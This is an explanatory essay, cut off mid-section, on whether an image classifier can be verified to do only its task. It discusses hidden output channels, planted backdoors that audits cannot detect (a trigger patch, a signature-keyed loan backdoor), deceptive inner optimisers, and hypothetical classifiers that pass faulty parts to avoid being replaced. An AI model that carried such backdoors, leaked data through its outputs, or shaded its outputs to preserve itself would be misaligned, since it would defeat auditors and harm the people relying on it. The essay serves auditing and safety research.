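# Can a classifier be verified to do only its task?

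## What it means for a classifier to do only its task

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Factories use classifiers to inspect parts, and hospitals use them to sort scans. Engineers often regard them as among the safest kinds of AI, because a classifier doesn't write text or operate machinery itself, and other software or people decide what to do with its labels. To check this safety argument for a particular classifier, someone has to show that the program does nothing besides its task.

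### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a colour image is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. The simplest classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and so arrives at a score. It repeats this for every label with a different set of weights, and returns the label with the highest score. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from a Stanford course, work through a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is

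1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

The score for "cat" is −96.8, the score for "ship" falls in between, and the classifier returns "dog". The scores are *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is the list of pixel values, *W* is the table of weights and *b* is the list of constants. With ten labels and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, *x* has 3,072 entries and *W* has 30,720. Many classifiers add a step called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities.

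A training algorithm sets the weights. It runs the classifier on thousands of labelled images, measures how far the scores are from the correct answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights normally stay fixed after training. The classifier then applies the same arithmetic to every new image and retains nothing from one image to the next.

A single layer of weighted sums is weak because it amounts to one template per label. Practical classifiers stack many layers, each taking weighted sums of the numbers the previous layer produced. A simple operation between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero, keeps the stack from being equivalent to a single layer. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) explains that early layers tend to respond to edges and contrasts of colour, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.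 That lecture concerns convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Transformers, a design from language processing, have largely displaced them since 2021. A classifier of either design is still what Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes as a single function from raw pixels to class scores. This is the best reason to think a classifier is harmless, but it is also the source of the problem, because the designer specifies only the function's inputs and outputs, and training determines what the numbers in between represent.

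### The classifier in its system

Suppose a factory makes steel brackets. A camera photographs each bracket, code shrinks the photograph, and a classifier gives one score for "sound" and one for "faulty". If "faulty" scores higher, a mechanical arm pushes the bracket off the belt. A log records the scores. An outside supplier trained the classifier and delivered it as a file of weights. An auditor has to judge a component made up of the classifier, its file of weights, the code that runs it, and its interface to the camera, the arm and the log.

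The code around a classifier can strongly affect its results. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a simple fault detector that compares each photograph, pixel by pixel, with stored photographs of flawless products. They replaced the code that resizes the photographs with a better version, which smooths away spurious fine detail. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the detector itself was unchanged. It had been relying partly on fine detail unrelated to the defects, and ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed this.

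### Why people want narrow components

There are reasons besides cost to want a component that does only one thing. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody build a biological or chemical weapon, and may be easier to understand mechanistically and to verify. More speculatively, they suggest that a collection of narrow tools may carry less risk of humans losing control, because acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills. They offer all these points tentatively, as motivation, and their experiments concern how to train a narrow model or cut one out of a broad one.

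They also observe that developers who want a model for one domain today usually take a large general model and train it further. So a component with only a few labels may contain a network with much broader capabilities. The bracket classifier might well have begun as a network trained on millions of varied photographs, with a two-label layer added at the end. The number of labels would then be a poor measure of how narrow the classifier is.

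### Four claims in one

"It only classifies" can mean any of these:

- Its labels are right on task inputs, meaning the photographs the factory will really give it, in their usual proportions.
- Its outputs carry nothing else.
- Nothing inside it pursues a goal.
- Nobody can repurpose it, that is, get it to perform a different task.

People move from one of these four to another without noticing, usually by inferring the other three from a good accuracy figure. The bracket factory example shows how much they differ.

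Suppose the supplier has trained the classifier so that the last decimal places of the "faulty" score encode which worker's glove appears at the edge of the photograph. Every label is correct and the arm rejects exactly the brackets it should, but anyone who can read the log can work out who was on shift. Or suppose that a dab of blue paint in one corner makes the classifier return "sound" for any bracket. This is a backdoor, and the dab is its trigger. Ordinary brackets carry no blue paint, so accuracy on task inputs stays perfect while a dishonest subcontractor can get any amount of scrap past the inspection. In both cases, the outputs also depend on something other than whether the bracket is faulty. The opposite failure is also easy to produce. A broken classifier that returns "sound" with the same score for every photograph leaks nothing but misses every fault.

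A classifier's outputs carry no information beyond a bracket's condition only if any two photographs of brackets in the same condition produce the same output, whatever else differs between them. A classifier that returns only labels and never errs meets this strict standard, but one that returns scores almost never does, because scores shift with the lighting and the angle of the shot. It is therefore more useful to ask how much other information the outputs carry, and about what. Labels alone can also carry other information if the classifier makes mistakes, because a hidden function can select which mistakes to make. At 10,000 brackets a day and an error rate of 1%, the pattern of errors could carry at most about 800 bits a day, roughly a hundred characters of text, to a reader who knows which labels were wrong.

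Neither the glove code nor the blue paint involves a goal. Each is fixed arithmetic that would give the same result if nobody read the log or shipped a bad bracket. Agent-like behaviour here means choosing outputs for their effects on the world, in a way that would change if those effects changed. For example, a classifier would show it by passing doubtful brackets because the factory replaces classifiers that reject too many, if it would reject the same brackets were that consequence removed. Such a classifier could label every bracket correctly for as long as correct labels served its goal. Whether a fixed function from pixels to scores could have such a goal depends partly on how agency is defined.

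A classifier can be repurposed even when the other three claims hold, that is, when it is accurate, leaks nothing and has no goals. An engineer who has the file can replace the last layer and train the result on a modest set of photographs to recognise the workers' hands. Conversely, a factory could seal the classifier in a chip that returns only a label, which would stop the engineer but leave the blue-paint backdoor working. So this claim depends heavily on who has the file and what the interface exposes.

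### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists worried about what a program's outputs might carry long before they worried about neural networks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data. Even if the customer has blocked all unauthorised access, the service can still do harm by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the data to its owner. Poor performance produces wrong outputs that the customer can see, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

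Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as a file that the service's owner collects later, and moves on to ones that are harder to prevent. The service may have to send its owner a copy of the customer's bill, and it can encode private data in the amount. Restricting the bill's format cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. A service can also signal to another program running at the same time by varying how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

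In the factory, the supplier's classifier corresponds to Lampson's service, the photographs to the private data, and the scores to the bill. Some of his requirements are easy to meet here. He insisted that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, and a classifier with fixed weights keeps none, provided the code around it doesn't either. His remedy for the bill is harder to apply. He proposed that the customer determine whatever goes into the legitimate channels, for example by computing the bill from a published price list. The factory can't do that with the label, because if it could work out the label itself, it wouldn't need the classifier. It can still narrow the channel by logging labels and discarding scores.

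According to lecture slides from Purdue, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply that systems could close the storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing the covert ones would reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had allowed a less demanding option, which was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. He also stressed that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. A factory can therefore partly confine a classifier that it does not understand.

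### Where hidden functions come from

A hidden function is anything beyond its stated task that a component computes and can express in its outputs. How the function got into the component greatly affects an auditor's chances of finding it.

One source is a malicious trainer. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), such a person might control part of the training data, the labels, the weights, or the source code of the training algorithm. Control of the code is a particular danger when a company outsources training to somebody with more computing power, as the bracket factory did. A malicious trainer can also prepare for the audit by choosing a trigger that no tester is likely to try.

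Training can also accidentally teach a network information that its task doesn't require. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of 500 people, which it did with 98.8% accuracy. They then trained a second model to identify the person from the output of the network's last inner layer. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 1.4% for always guessing the most common person. The first network had not been trained to identify people, and gender and identity were barely correlated in the data. The researchers read this information from inside the network, though, and the gender label alone does not reveal it. It leaks when the interface exposes the inner layer, as in systems that compute the first layers on a phone and send the result to a remote server for the rest.

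A later user can adapt the same inner layers to a new task. Song and Shmatikov did this by attaching new final layers to trained networks, using datasets too small to train an accurate model from scratch. An auditor could examine the original component flawlessly and still miss the new task, because it did not exist until the user added it.

### Access, and problems that computers cannot solve quickly

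An auditor's chances of success also depend on how much access the supplier gives. With black-box access, an auditor can submit images and observe the outputs. White-box access adds the architecture and every weight. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes various levels of access between the two and treats training data and documentation as a separate kind of access, whereas NIST counts training data as part of white-box knowledge. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations of AI models still work with black-box access. Its basic limitation is that testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. The number of possible 32-by-32 colour images is a 1 followed by nearly 7,400 zeros, and a trigger can be anywhere among the untested images.

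How much the extra access helps depends on the claim under audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained populations of small classifiers and then trained neural networks to audit them. One task was to detect when a developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who received only labels did no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, access to the raw score improved auditors' results by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average, access to the hidden layers hardly mattered, since the outputs already contain the answer. These classifiers took five numbers as input rather than photographs,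 and a better auditor might do more with the same access. Still, it makes sense that extra access helps more with checking where an output came from than with checking a claim about average outputs.

Even with white-box access to all the weights, it can be hard to work out what follows from them. For example, an inspector might want to know whether any photograph within some stated range gets a "faulty" score above 0.9 from a given network. Running the network once is enough to confirm that a particular photograph does, but finding one, or showing that none exists, may require searching an enormous set. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all of NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists,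 but nobody has proved it. NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If a question about networks is NP-complete and that belief is right, no method answers it quickly for every network, but the bracket classifier in particular may still be easy to check.

Cryptography has a stronger requirement. Its problems must be hard on instances that someone can generate at random. Multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but no published method for ordinary computers quickly recovers them from the product. The belief that no efficient method exists is a hardness assumption. A proof that relies on such an assumption shows that anyone who could efficiently detect the backdoor could also efficiently solve the problem assumed to be hard. If the assumption is false, the proof no longer shows that the backdoor is hard to detect. As long as the assumption holds, a malicious trainer can deliberately choose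 a hard instance and build the backdoor around it, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to do this by accident.

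## Arguments about whether a classifier can be an agent

The argument that a classifier can't be an agent starts with its design. The bracket classifier's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn from what happens after it returns a label. It keeps no information from one photograph to the next, so it can't carry out a plan in stages. It performs the same number of operations on every photograph, so it can't do more computation for a case that matters more. Its only output is a label from a short list, and other machines and people act on that label.

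A frozen classifier can't get better at fooling an auditor during the audit. But programs with the same form play games well enough that people naturally describe them as trying to win.

### A classifier with 18 labels

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, 2015) describes networks trained to play Atari 2600 games. Each network takes the last four frames from the screen and gives each possible action a score, and the program around the network performs the action with the highest score. There are up to 18 actions, because the joystick can point in eight directions or rest in the centre, with its button up or down. Someone with only the weights file would see an image classifier with up to 18 labels.

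Such a network can play well despite the limits that seemed to exclude agency. It needs little memory because the screen shows the results of its earlier moves. It can't deliberate longer over a hard position, but it chooses again several times a second. Its labels affect the game because somebody connected them to a joystick.

The Go program AlphaGo is an even closer case. DeepMind first trained its policy network, which proposes moves, as an ordinary classifier, with board positions as inputs and expert players' moves as labels. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that the policy network plays at a high level even without the search procedure it is normally paired with. Although the network is entirely reactive, "it wants to win" describes its behaviour far more briefly than a list of its weights does.

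So a network's form alone doesn't determine whether it is an agent. The bracket classifier differs from the Atari network in two other ways. Its training compared each label with an answer a person had already chosen, whereas the Atari network was rewarded for points its own actions scored. The Atari network's outputs also largely determine its next input, while rejecting a bracket has little influence on the next photograph.

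### Tools and services

The debate about whether useful AI has to be an agent is older than these networks. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of powerful AI. He thought it had neglected the possibility of "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky suggested that a much more capable program could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some aim and explaining the result to its user.

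Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the following month that nobody can judge a plan for something unprecedented as easily as a driver can judge a route. He added that a program that searches for such plans needs a measure of what makes a plan good, and if the measure is wrong, the plan will harm the people who follow it. Labels are usually much easier to check than plans, so Karnofsky's argument is stronger when applied to classifiers. But his argument also relies on a person deciding what to do with the output, and in the bracket factory the label goes straight to the arm.

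Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the tool view to very advanced AI. He argued that people want AI for the tasks it performs, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and that a large collection of specialised services could cover all of these tasks, including developing new services. Agents would be one product among others, and nobody would need a single general agent to get the benefits. He also listed ways to constrain a component without understanding its internals. Developers can limit the information the component receives, compress the component into a smaller model, train it on a focused curriculum, and restart it from a saved state so that it retains nothing from earlier runs.

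Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he left open how to prevent agent-like behaviour from arising when many services interact. The usual definition of a service, given in a wiki entry edited by Sotala (2020), is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The entry counts agents trained by reinforcement learning as services if they work in separate episodes, so the Atari player is a service too. This definition doesn't separate services from agents either, because a component can stay within these bounds and still choose its outputs for their effects.

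### Learned optimisers

If a classifier does choose outputs for their effects, it must have an internal mechanism for choosing them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce such a mechanism. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The paper puts image classifiers in the same category because, although training optimises them for low error, "in general" they don't optimise anything themselves.

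Their explanation of when training would produce an optimiser uses a simple model. Suppose a task comes in *N* varieties, each of which requires a completely different way of acting. Training has a budget *P*, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate behaviours. It costs *f*(*x*) of this budget to build a network that can apply *x* bits of search of its own to whatever case it meets. Training spreads the rest of the budget over all the varieties, so the total for each case is

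(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

One more bit of internal search adds 1 to this total and subtracts *f*′(*x*)/*N*, where *f*′(*x*) is the extra training effort needed to build that bit. Search is therefore worth building as long as *f*′(*x*) is less than *N*. *N* is large in a varied world, which favors search, but it is small for a classifier that inspects one kind of bracket under one camera, so fixed rules of thumb are a better use of training effort there.

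Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model and name other influences on whether a network learns to search. Memory makes search more likely because it gives a network more time to compute. A penalty on running time makes search less likely, while a preference for short descriptions makes it more likely, since a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Most of this is evidence against search in a narrow classifier, but it is weaker evidence for a bracket classifier that began as a large network trained on millions of varied images. The fixed number of operations doesn't exclude search, because a deep network can still perform a few steps of it, and researchers have since found signs of planning inside some game-playing networks.

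However, an optimiser in this sense does not have to be agent-like. A classifier might compare several possible outlines with the photograph and keep the one that fits best. That would be an internal search, but its objective would concern only the photograph, so the answer would be the same whatever the arm did with the bracket. To choose labels for their effects, the network would also need an internal estimate of those effects. Training on fixed answers does not directly reward the network for building such an estimate.

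The labels may indirectly reward agency, because people chose them. If the factory's inspectors passed doubtful brackets whenever they were behind on a monthly quota, and the photographs carried a date stamp, a network could reduce its error by modelling the inspectors' motives. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about other optimisers might reuse the same machinery to optimise for itself. In the bracket factory, a simple rule about dates would probably work with much less computation, but the suggestion is more plausible for networks that predict complicated human judgements.

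### Can the smallest circuit contain an agent?

If an agent inside a network is unnecessary machinery, using the smallest network that does the job might exclude it. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked a theoretical version of this question: can the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem be a "daemon"? A boolean circuit is made of simple logic gates connected without loops. A classifier that passes each image once through its layers amounts to such a circuit when it runs on a computer. A daemon, in Christiano's sense, predicts well because doing so serves some goal of its own, and it may stop predicting well when circumstances change.

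Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon. Suppose a circuit computes, on every input, whether predicting well would serve its goal, and the answer is always yes. Replacing that computation with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions, so the original wasn't the smallest.

This is difficult to turn into a proof. The natural approach is to give a procedure that converts any daemon into a smaller circuit for the same problem. The procedure would have to remove the reasoning about goals, but that reasoning may be mixed with the useful computation. In the extreme case, the two are cryptographically scrambled together, and no efficient procedure can separate them. Christiano regarded the lack of a clear definition of "daemon" as the most serious obstacle.

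Commenters soon raised cases that the intuition doesn't cover. One was that a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game may have to contain a working model of the opponent, including the opponent's goals. Another commenter gave the example of evolution: people seek tasty food and friends because doing so used to lead to more descendants, and they still seek them when it no longer does. Building in such subgoals can take less computation than working everything out from the final goal, so the smallest circuit might well have them. Christiano agreed, and concluded that his argument could work only against daemons that perform well as a means to something else.

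Hubinger later offered a counterexample of that remaining kind, a circuit that has to handle many tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". With enough tasks, the smallest circuit may be one that trains a small model inside itself each time and uses that model's answer. The outer circuit is then as small as possible, but the inner models it trains need not be, and on some task the inner model may be deceptive. A later comment under *Open question* calls the argument a reasonably convincing answer. Critics questioned the argument's premise, because a circuit with good rules already built in might be smaller than one that has to learn them.

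The counterexample requires a network that learns while it runs. The bracket classifier doesn't learn this way, because it receives a single photograph and no training examples. A large general model that sorts images according to examples in its instructions is much closer to such a network, even if the factory uses it only to return "sound" or "faulty". Neither result applies directly to trained networks, since ordinary training doesn't find the smallest circuit for a task. At most, the debate gives a reason to prefer small networks with fixed tasks.

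### Agents and devices

These arguments concern what training is likely to produce. Several researchers have instead proposed formal tests that an auditor could in principle apply to a particular system. Orseau and colleagues treat the question as a comparison between two explanations of a record of behaviour. A "device" explanation maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts in the best way to achieve it. Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

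P(agent) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d),

where *M*ₐ is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, give to the observed outputs, and *M*_d is the same quantity for the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds against its being an agent were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour were about 900 to one. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls.

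To apply the test, an auditor needs a record of inputs and outputs, a model of how outputs affect later inputs, and a list of possible goals, but not access to the weights. For a classifier, the result depends heavily on the list of goals. If the list contains only goals about what future photographs will show, and the labels don't influence those photographs, every label serves every goal equally well. The agent explanations then predict random labels, so the test strongly favours the device explanation. If the auditor adds the goal of labelling brackets correctly, the two explanations become about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which can be described either as following a rule or as trying to keep the room at a set temperature.

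### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a record of a system's behaviour can't show whether the system has a goal or produces the result by chance. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't trying to. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition the rock isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

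In their example, a mouse chooses between two squares on an icy floor. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this will go left. The test is to make such interventions and check whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes.

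In the factory, the auditor could rewire the arm so that it discards brackets labelled "sound" and keeps those labelled "faulty". The frozen classifier would still return the same labels, so it isn't an agent by this definition. The frozen Atari network isn't one either, because it would keep pushing the joystick left after somebody had swapped left and right. Kenton and colleagues accept this result. They think a trained policy generally isn't an agent but the training process and the policy together are, and that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Biehl and Virgo, instead examines only the finished machine, to see whether its internal states can count as beliefs in some decision problem.

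The training process distinguishes the two networks. If DeepMind had trained the Atari network with the controls swapped, the network would have learned to push the other way. If the factory rewired the arm and the supplier then retrained the bracket classifier on the same labelled photographs, the result would be the same as before, apart from random variation, because the training reduces error on the labels and is unaffected by what happens to the brackets.

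This is perhaps the best argument that an ordinary classifier isn't an agent, but an auditor can't confirm it from the weights alone and needs the training data and training code. The experiment with the frozen classifier also has a gap, because a network can respond to a change only if its input contains some sign of it. The labels might change if the arm is visible at the edge of the photograph, or if a backdoor's trigger signals that an inspection is under way. The auditor would have to vary both the effects of the labels and any sign of those effects in the input.

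### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They start from a possible goal and consider every level of success that somebody pursuing it could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. The score shows how much better the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts the system's actual choices than random guessing would. For a single choice among *k* options, it is

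the average of log *p*(choice | situation) − log(1/*k*),

where *p* is the probability that the best-fitting behaviour gives to the choice. A mouse that goes towards visible cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. With 18 options the maximum is 2.89.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the bracket classifier, taking the goal to be that sound brackets stay on the belt and faulty ones leave it. A classifier that is right 99% of the time scores 0.64, close to the maximum, so it is more goal-directed by this measure than the 80% mouse. This is no cause for alarm, because people built the classifier for that purpose and its choices fit it. But a high score can't be used to tell a good sorting rule from an inner drive to sort.

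The score becomes more useful when the auditor chooses a different target, such as whether the factory renews the supplier's contract. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any target its choices can't affect, so a factory can rule out this kind of goal-directedness by cutting any connection between the system's choices and the target. If the choices can affect the target, measuring the score requires running other ways of labelling in the same environment and observing the target, which is practical in a simulation but hardly with real contracts.

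A low score also proves little, because the auditor may not have thought of the right target. If the auditor instead uses the classifier's own labels as the target, every fixed rule gets the maximum score. The score is also an average over the situations the system normally encounters, so a goal that affects one photograph in a million would hardly change it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining the mechanism inside a network might eventually overcome some of these problems.

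Some definitions of an agent are so broad that no test is needed to show that a classifier meets them. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which covers any classifier that ends in a softmax. They study when several such agents can combine to the benefit of all of them, and prove that this is impossible with only two outcomes. The bracket classifier is an agent by this definition, whether or not it would ever pass a faulty bracket to avoid being replaced.

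### When decisions shape the training data

The argument from training relies on the classifier having no effect on the labelled photographs, which often stops being true once a system is in use. For instance, the bracket factory might collect new training data from customers' complaints. Customers can complain only about brackets that the classifier passed, so each version of the classifier helps to determine what the next one learns.

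*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyzes predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In its setup, the data come from a distribution *D*(*θ*) that depends on *θ*, the weights of the model in use, rather than from a fixed distribution as in ordinary machine learning. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

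Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. Let the true default rate be 10% plus half the predicted rate. A lender that starts by predicting zero observes 10%, retrains and predicts 10%, observes 15%, then 17.5%, and gradually approaches 20%. A prediction of 20% is exactly right, partly because it led the lender to charge more interest. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure is suitably well behaved. If the data respond more strongly, retraining may never settle.

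Each round of training in this loop only fits the latest data, so no part of the loop has 20% as a goal. Something closer to a goal appears when a process selects models for their performance over several rounds, because a model can then score better by changing its own future inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) discusses a content recommender judged on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by learning what its users like, as intended, or by changing who its users are or what they like. The paper calls the incentive to change users or their preferences hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

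Their experiments showed that a change in the training method can reveal the incentive. In one test, an action lowered the learner's immediate reward but raised its reward at the next step. They wanted a learner that ignores this later benefit. They then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. Some learners began to take the action, although the inner training rewarded only the immediate result. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, also sometimes failed the test. In a simulated recommender, the strongest outer loops achieved higher accuracy by shifting the population of users.

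Krueger and colleagues also got the learners to pass the test by moving them between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer inherited the results of its own actions. These small simulations show that the behaviour the test detects can arise, but not how often it does in commercial systems.

A recommender can have an incentive to influence users even if it is trained on clicks predicted by a model of the user. Kenton and colleagues examined this design, which was proposed so that the recommender would gain nothing from changing the real user. If developers fit the user model to records of past users, it will already reflect how recommendations change people. If people responded differently to recommendations, the user model would be different, and so would the recommender. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the recommender is then influencing people in a goal-directed way.

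The bracket factory could create such a loop without retraining anything. If it replaces its classifier every year and favours suppliers whose classifiers reject few brackets, then after several years its classifiers will tend to pass doubtful brackets, even if none of them represents the factory or its preferences. An auditor who inspected the latest classifier might find an ordinary network. The adaptation to consequences would happen in the purchasing policy, which can still influence the labels.

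### Predictors without goals

Some researchers want to build very capable AI that is a predictor and not an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, called for non-agentic "AI scientists" in 2023. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighting those theories by their probability. The system would be useful for research, and also as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. As a guardrail, it would be a kind of classifier.

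Their main argument for its safety is that a well-posed question has one correct probability, given the data and the prior assumptions. The better a system is trained to approach that probability, the less room it has to choose an answer for its effects. This argument describes the ideal result of training, but Christiano worried that imperfect training might find a system that predicts well for reasons of its own. Another difficulty is performative prediction, in which people act on the published answer. More than one answer may then be self-fulfilling, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which to give. The designers can avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, but then the answer may be wrong once people see it.

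Users can also turn a predictor into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it to find which of several actions is most likely to achieve some goal, then carries out that action. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, and no property of the predictor itself can remove it. Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the approach. In 2026 Scientist AI is still a research programme, and nobody has yet demonstrated that a trained predictor has no hidden goals.

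## Proofs that some hidden functions cannot be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some kinds of classifier, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection method will reveal, even if the auditor has white-box access and can read every weight. The proof relies on standard hardness assumptions and covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

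In their example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The input is the applicant's name, age, income and address, and the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back from training and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it compute, for any application, a tiny change that turns a refusal into an approval, such as new last digits in the amount requested. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to applicants who expect a refusal.

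The bank's test misses the right change because it almost never occurs by chance, like the blue paint in the bracket factory. The change can also be too small for anyone to notice, unlike the paint.

### Undetectability as a game

The definition of "undetectable" is easiest to follow as a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a classifier with the agreed algorithm. On tails, the referee uses the malicious trainer's method, which produces a classifier and a key, and hides the key. The auditor receives the classifier, knows how both methods work, and has to say which one produced it. The auditor's advantage is

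|2 × P(correct answer) − 1|,

which is 0 for somebody who guesses and 1 for somebody who is always right. An auditor who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger, for example as the number of inputs grows. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers usually also require the advantage to shrink faster than one divided by any such power, and call such an advantage negligible.

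The auditor can only query the classifier in the black-box version of the game, but can also inspect its weights in the white-box version. The auditor can win either version without finding the trigger, because any clue that separates backdoored classifiers from honest ones is enough. White-box undetectability therefore means that no efficient statistical test on the weights can tell the two apart.

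### Why testing inputs fails

The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can check the mark, but nobody without the key can forge it. The backdoored classifier mislabels only inputs whose small details encode a valid signature. An auditor without the key can't produce such an input, so every test gives the same label as the honest classifier.

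Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor of this type exists for every training procedure and every kind of classifier, including the one in the bracket factory, provided that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate a one-way function quickly but can't efficiently reverse it, and cryptographers can build signatures from any such function. Someone who has seen many altered applications still can't alter a new one to trigger the backdoor, just as having many signed letters doesn't enable a forger to sign another.

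An auditor with the weights is in a better position, because this construction doesn't hide the part of the network that checks signatures. Even so, the auditor couldn't find an input on which the classifier gives a different output from the original. The bank could reject Snoogle's classifier as suspicious, but it couldn't show a court any application that the classifier had wrongly approved.

Further training might not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, making it only slightly larger, so that it computes the same function and the usual training method doesn't change it. But most engineers would be suspicious of a network that training never changes.

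### Why reading the weights fails

The white-box theorems cover much narrower classes of network. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method in which training sets only the last layer. The classifier returns the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where *x* is the input, the *g*ᵢ are lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the *b*ᵢ are random shifts. Training leaves all of these alone and adjusts only the *w*ᵢ.

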